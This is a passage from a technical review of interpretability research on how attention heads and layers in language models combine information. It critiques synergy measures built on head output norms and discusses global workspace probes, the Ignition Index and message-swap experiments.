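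The third experiment trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice made no significant difference. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half.

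Those figures look large partly because repeated runs of the same kind differed little, and each condition had only five runs. The researchers also scored each run by its best checkpoint on the benchmark itself, which raises all three scores and so is unlikely to explain the ranking.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that the rank identifies heads that matter for these tasks, but they don't show why.

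### From output norms to context

The synergy calculation uses the output norms of two heads as its sources and the same heads' norms one token later as its target. It does not use the words of the prompt or the model's answer. To conclude that the middle layers integrate context globally, we would have to assume that synergy between the two heads' norms reflects the combination of information from different tokens.

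The norm of a head's output doesn't show what the head read. For a head that mostly attends to a sink, the series of norms mainly records when the head becomes active. Two heads that become active at the same tokens may look redundant even if one reads a name from the prompt and the other reads the previous word. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and can't capture everything a head's output encodes.

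The short prompts also limit what the study can show about distance. A typical one asks how many apples are left after giving away 5 of 15. Even at the end of the reply, a head had little more than 100 tokens to attend to.

#### Synergy between unrelated heads

The definition of redundancy creates a further problem. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study used the minimum rule described above. Extended to two points in time, the rule takes the smallest mutual information between any of the earlier sources and any of the later targets:

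$$I_\cap(\alpha\to\beta)=\min_{A\in\alpha,\;B\in\beta} I\left(X_t^{A};X_{t+1}^{B}\right)$$

Suppose heads A and B are completely independent. Each has a norm that is either high or low, with equal probability, and that stays the same at the next token. The formula then gives these values in bits, where "either" means that each head alone must supply the information:

| Earlier / later | Either | A | B | Both |
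|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Persistent redundancy is the top left entry, which is 0. To get persistent synergy, we add the four corners and the four inner cells and subtract the other eight, which gives 4 + 2 − 4 = 2 bits. So two heads that have nothing to do with each other get the largest possible score for persistent synergy, because the pair has only 2 bits of information about its future in total. (Some of the other 14 parts are negative and balance the sum.)

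A high rank may therefore mean only that a head's norm changes slowly and independently of the other heads. The removal results could then have another explanation, because a head that behaves unlike any other may be hard to replace whether or not it combines information. The training result doesn't rule this out, since heads could become less alike as they learn different functions.

Researchers could check whether synergy reflects heads combining information by pairing one head's series with another head's series from a different prompt. Heads can't interact across prompts, so any synergy in these pairs would come from the measure or from trends all replies share. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't describe this control.

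#### Pairs, larger groups and depth

Measuring only pairs of heads can also miss real combination. For example, if an output depends on whether an odd number of three bits are 1, all three bits together determine it, but no two reveal anything about it. Riedl and Rosas say the original study's result reflects the density of pairwise synergy and leaves out synergy among larger groups. Rosas co-wrote that study, so the two are not independent critics.

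In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) measured groups of three heads within a layer, using the positions each head attends to most, and reported redundancy in every group. But nearly all the pairs in BERT's first layer have an estimated 6.215 units of shared information, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. The estimate reaches this maximum when every example produces a different pattern in each head, regardless of how the heads are related. Whether larger groups of heads combine information remains an open question.

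The comparison with random heads doesn't control for depth. Suppose a model has 30 layers with equal numbers of heads, and the most synergistic quarter all lie in the middle ten. Disturbing them affects 75 percent of the heads in those layers, while disturbing a random quarter affects about 25 percent of the heads in every layer. Disturbing the synergistic heads could do more harm simply because it leaves the middle layers with so few working heads. Concentration can't be the whole explanation, since the redundant heads are concentrated in the outer layers and disturbing them did the least harm. But the middle layers may be more sensitive to damage for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked heads from the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. The training experiment has the same problem.

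### Later work on rules and layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same norms and the same two parts of the decomposition to five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, using replies to ten GSM8K questions. Synergy was again strongest in the middle layers. When they measured the MLPs alone, however, it rose gradually with depth instead of peaking in the middle, so the profile depends partly on which components are measured.

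They also removed heads from Gemma3-12B-IT. Accuracy fell most when they removed the most synergistic heads first, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed the most redundant heads first. This extends the original result to another model, but the comparison with random heads doesn't show whether the heads' depth explains the difference. The researchers acknowledge that measuring pairs of heads may miss interactions in larger groups and between attention and MLPs.

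Another of their experiments tests combination more directly. They wrote short sequences that follow a pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both have the form ABBA. They trained a probe to recognise the pattern from what a single layer adds to the residual stream at the last token. The training and test sequences used different words, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising words.

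The probe did best on the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was also harder to recover. No single word reveals whether a sequence is ABBA or ABAB, so the model must have compared words at different positions by those layers. This is better evidence of combination than the norms provide. It doesn't prove that the comparison happens in the layer where the probe succeeds, since that layer may be rewriting a result from an earlier one. Another limitation is that the sequences are only a few words long.

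One could instead change the inputs to find out what a head carries. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) compares a head's behaviour on normal and altered inputs to estimate how much of its information comes from the image and how much from the text. Its synergy term can be negative, and the paper says it isn't a true measure of synergy. Still, the comparison links a head to the content of its input, which a norm cannot do.

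### The middle peak and the two-phase account

The two-phase account, in which the lower layers gather context and the upper layers process it, seems to conflict with a core in the middle layers and redundancy in the early ones. Whether it does depends on what "integration" means. Riedl and Rosas point out that the word covers both redundancy, when many parts share the same information, and synergy, when parts contribute different pieces to a result. Early layers would integrate in the first sense if they copy the same context to many tokens, and middle layers would integrate in the second sense if they combine those copies.

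The norms can't confirm this division of roles because they don't show which heads bring in context. Zhang, Shen and colleagues have more relevant evidence. They skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt, then generated the answer with all layers active. The skipped layer could therefore affect the answer only through what later tokens took from the prompt. Skipping middle layers caused the largest disturbances.

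This result matches Csordás and colleagues' finding that the last layers supply little to later tokens, but here the middle layers contribute more than the earliest ones. Neither experiment measures what a layer reads from other tokens.

That gap matters most for the late layers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues associate the outer layers of Qwen3-8B-Base with preserving information, but the strongest retrieval heads that Gema and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B are near the output. Layers that score low on synergy can therefore be essential for bringing in distant context.

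### Workspace studies

Other studies examine whether language models have a global workspace, a hypothesised shared store whose contents many processes can access. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness, but the studies described here test only whether models select, share and use information as the theory describes. The residual stream is an obvious candidate because every later layer can read it.

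Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read its contents with a tool called the Jacobian lens. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, explain the tool and extend it to models that process images. For each layer $\ell$, the lens estimates how a small change in a token's vector $h_{\ell,p}$ affects the final vectors at that position and all later ones, averaged over positions and many texts:

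$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{q\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,q}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big],\qquad \text{readout}(h)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}[J_\ell h]\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each word. If "bicycle" ranks near the top of the readout in layer 15, the vector contains something that tends to make the model output "bicycle", at the current token or a later one.

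Huang and Wang report that the lens also supplies directions for changing a concept inside the model, and that Gurnee and colleagues used it to identify functional and structural properties associated with a workspace. In experiments with image models, Huang and Wang changed concepts in intermediate layers and redirected the answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning, so the later layers use the concepts the lens finds.

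They also found that the question affects which concepts from the same image are easiest to read, such as an object's name or its colour. This is relevant to whether heads combine information, because the image's contribution then depends on the text. Concepts became readable early in training, but the question reliably affected which ones were easiest to read only later.

The lens averages over texts and sums over later positions, so it doesn't show which head or layer brought a concept in or which token the concept came from.

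#### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looks for a sudden transition. In the workspace theory, information that crosses a threshold "ignites" and becomes available throughout the system. Rahbar trained probes on each layer of 12 models to recover linguistic properties, such as whether a determiner agrees with its noun. A curve fitted to the probes' accuracy gives the index $\beta$, which is high if accuracy rises abruptly from one layer to the next:

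$$f(\ell)=y_{\min}+\frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{1+e^{-\beta(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

The average index was 130.0 for ordinary Transformers and 68.7 for Mamba models, which have no attention. When Rahbar shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn, the index fell from 113.1 to 11.8. Rahbar suggests that attention makes the transition sharper by sharing information globally.

The numbers are hard to interpret. By the paper's formula, accuracy completes most of its rise within $4.39/\beta$ layers. For an index of 130, that is 0.03 of a layer, which is too short to measure with only one measurement per layer. The fitted value also reached the upper limit of 300 in 23 percent of cases. Excluding those cases lowers the averages to 77.2 and 36.4, but the gap remains.

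A sharp rise doesn't require global context either. A determiner usually stands close to its noun, so a layer that reads a few words back could produce the rise. Rahbar didn't remove any heads or block any attention, and the Transformers differ from Mamba in ways other than attention. By Rahbar's count, the results did not confirm three of the four hypotheses stated in advance, including the hypothesis that larger models would have sharper transitions.

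### Swapping a message to see who combines

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a test that distinguishes passing on an answer from working one out. Suppose one part of a network stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. When the network is asked where the football is, the first part could send the holder's name to the second, which looks up that person's location. Or the first part may already have the location and send that. In both cases the network answers correctly and fails if the researcher cuts the connection, so cutting it doesn't distinguish between them.

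They solve this by replacing the message with one from a different input, chosen so that each possibility leads to a different answer. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

| What the receiving part does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | room |
| Passes on the other input's answer | kitchen |
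| Combines "Bill" with its own information | hospital |

He and Wu first tried the test on four small networks, two built to pass on answers and two built to combine information. The test identified the right process in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to language models of 6.9 million parameters, whose parts can exchange information only through a learned workspace. The share of answers that matched what combination predicts was 0.4 percent without a swap and 97.2 percent with one.

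Two other models had the same architecture and differed only in their training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed when He and Wu switched off the workspace. The swap showed that one model passed on finished answers in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined information in all 512. Removal gave the same result for both models, which is strong evidence that removal experiments can't establish that a model combines information.

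The researchers also found that the message works by changing where the receiving part looks in its own memory. Each part searches its memory using queries, much as an attention head does. When the researchers kept the new message but restored the original queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the changed queries, they reproduced the effect of the swap, also in 2,047 cases.

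Swapping can also reveal a contribution that removal misses, because a model may use a route that it could almost do without. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the parts, so that either route was enough. Switching off the workspace reduced their correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Swapping the message changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones expected if the models combine information, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of matching size.

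The protocol also worked, less completely, on an ordinary Transformer. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct generated a name and later looked it up in a table of codes. Swapping the name's internal vector raised the number of answers expected if the model combines information from 12 to 71 out of 128. He and Wu then intervened on the answer position's attention weights in the layers where it attends to the table. In 70 of the 72 answers that the swap had changed, restoring the original weights brought back the original answer, and installing only the weights from the swapped run reproduced the new one. With random weights as a control, this happened in only 2 of the 72.

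In these cases, changing where a token attends was enough to change how the model combined a name with a table. This is direct causal evidence, which output norms don't provide. But the task was a simple lookup, and the researchers knew in advance where the name and the table were. Using the test on a layer in the synergistic core would require replacing what that layer reads from one passage while leaving a second passage intact. It would also require texts for which copying and combining lead to different answers.
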